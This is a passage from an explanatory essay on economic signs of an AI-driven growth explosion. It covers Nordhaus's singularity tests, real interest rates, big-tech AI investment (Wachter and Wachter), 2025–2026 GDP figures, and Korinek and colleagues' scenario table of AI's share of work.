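In a paper first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests that could show whether a singularity was approaching. Aghion and colleagues cite the paper as an economist's review of the idea.

His tests, like Jones and Tonetti's evidence from computers, depend on whether cheap computing can easily replace other inputs. If it can, the fastest-improving part of the economy eventually becomes the largest, and growth accelerates.

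If a singularity were approaching, capital's share of income should be rising, computers and software should be making up more of the capital stock, capital should be growing faster than output, and productivity growth should be speeding up. Nordhaus found the first two trends. Most of his other tests failed, including the one for productivity, whose growth had slowed. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

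His data end before modern AI, so his verdict is out of date, but his tests are still useful. Capital's share of income is especially informative because it differs so much between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, rising from 40% to 55% by 2030 in the extreme scenario but only to 40.6% in the modest one. A rise of ten points within a few years would strongly support the view that an explosion is coming soon. A rise of one or two points would leave the question largely open, since weaker competition between companies could also cause it.

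Nordhaus's tests would give little warning if AI became able to do most jobs within a year or two, because his indicators could look ordinary until shortly before growth took off.

### What interest rates imply

Long-term interest rates reveal something about what investors expect. People who think they will soon be much richer have less reason to save, and firms that expect a boom want to borrow more. Both push up the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. In the standard theory,

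real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption per person

where γ measures how much people dislike having less now and more later. With impatience at 1%, γ at 1 and expected growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 10% for the next decade, the ten-year rate would be 11%.

In 2025 the ten-year real rate in the United States was about 2%, so investors as a group were not expecting an explosion within ten years. They could still have thought one was possible. In the example above, a 20% chance of 10% growth raises the ten-year rate by only about 1.2 percentage points, and government borrowing or central bank policy could hide a change of that size.

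A rise in interest rates of several percentage points with no other obvious cause would suggest that investors expected something dramatic, though not necessarily growth, since people who expected AI to kill them would also have less reason to save. Continued low rates would favour the sceptics, but only if investors are good at judging a technology that experts disagree about.

Uncertainty weakens the test further. In the model in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), long-run growth averages about 7% a year, but the rate on safe loans rises by only half a percentage point. Because the growth is so uncertain, people in the model value safe assets more, which holds the safe rate down. The extra return they demand for holding shares rises by about three percentage points. Low safe rates are therefore better evidence against a widely expected explosion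 than against a risky one.

### What investment implies

Wachter and Wachter infer growth from what technology companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Company forecasts imply about $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027. The 2026 figure equals 2.4% of American GDP, while telecommunications investment reached 1.5% in the late 1990s.

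They then ask how productive AI would have to become for this spending to pay off. In their model, companies add capital until the last dollar just earns its cost, so the size of an increase in investment can be used to infer the productivity gain the companies expect. To justify the spending estimated for 2027, productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7, which would add about five percentage points to GDP by 2030.

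To get their larger figures, Wachter and Wachter also assume that two more jumps of the same size could happen before 2030, each with a 50% chance, which they choose to represent maximum uncertainty. If both happen, which has a 25% chance under these odds, the added growth comes to 58 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or about 40 according to its introduction. For the years after 2030, they use share prices to estimate that the chance of another jump is about 4% a year.

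The spending itself therefore supports a little over one percentage point of extra growth a year. That is more than ten times Acemoglu's forecast, but it still fits Moll and Imas's baseline better than an explosion. The estimate also depends on the companies being right, since the method, as Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* notes, extrapolates from what AI firms appear to believe. Telecommunications companies invested heavily in the 1990s too, and many went bankrupt. A company may also invest because it fears falling behind its rivals, even if the industry as a whole is spending too much.

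If investment keeps doubling and AI revenue grows fast enough to pay for the data centres, the case for an early explosion is stronger. Large losses and cancelled projects would make the slow path more likely, at least for the next several years.

### What growth figures show so far

US growth was still moderate in mid-2026, and the productivity statistics had barely picked up. Wachter and Wachter report that real GDP rose by 2.2% over the year to the end of 2025, close to the 2% that Korinek and colleagues assume for an economy without AI.

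Part of that growth came from building and equipping data centres. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the growth, or roughly 0.4 percentage points. Without AI spending, companies' investment in equipment would have fallen.

Data centre construction is weak evidence of automation. A new data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not the AI it runs ever replaces a worker. Those who predict an explosion can therefore explain a building boom as its first stage, while sceptics can explain it as an ordinary investment cycle.

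National accounts also record AI unevenly. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP counts the huge spending on equipment immediately, while firms often treat the cost of training models and preparing data as an operating expense rather than an investment. GDP can therefore overstate what AI contributes now and understate the gains that spread to other industries.

But even perfect accounts could not yet show which forecast is right. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios start from the same readings in mid-2026, and before then they differ by only a few tenths of a percent of GDP. Ordinary revisions to the figures can be that large. The executives in the Bendheim Center's survey likewise report that AI has had little effect on productivity over the past three years but expect it to double productivity growth over the next three.

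The share of work done with AI should separate the scenarios sooner than GDP does. Korinek and colleagues assume that both AI's reach and its use follow S-shaped curves, which imply these shares of all work in the economy:

| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
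| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

Surveys probably could not tell these shares apart at the start of 2027, but by 2028 the extreme figure is more than three times the modest one. Korinek said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two would show how fast capabilities improve and spread. Other economic shocks could hide AI's early effects on GDP, which is another reason to measure its use directly.

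A reading near 7% in 2028 would make growth above 10% by 2030 much more plausible. It would be weaker evidence about 30% growth, because that would probably also require machines to take over physical work, which these scenarios assume will not happen.
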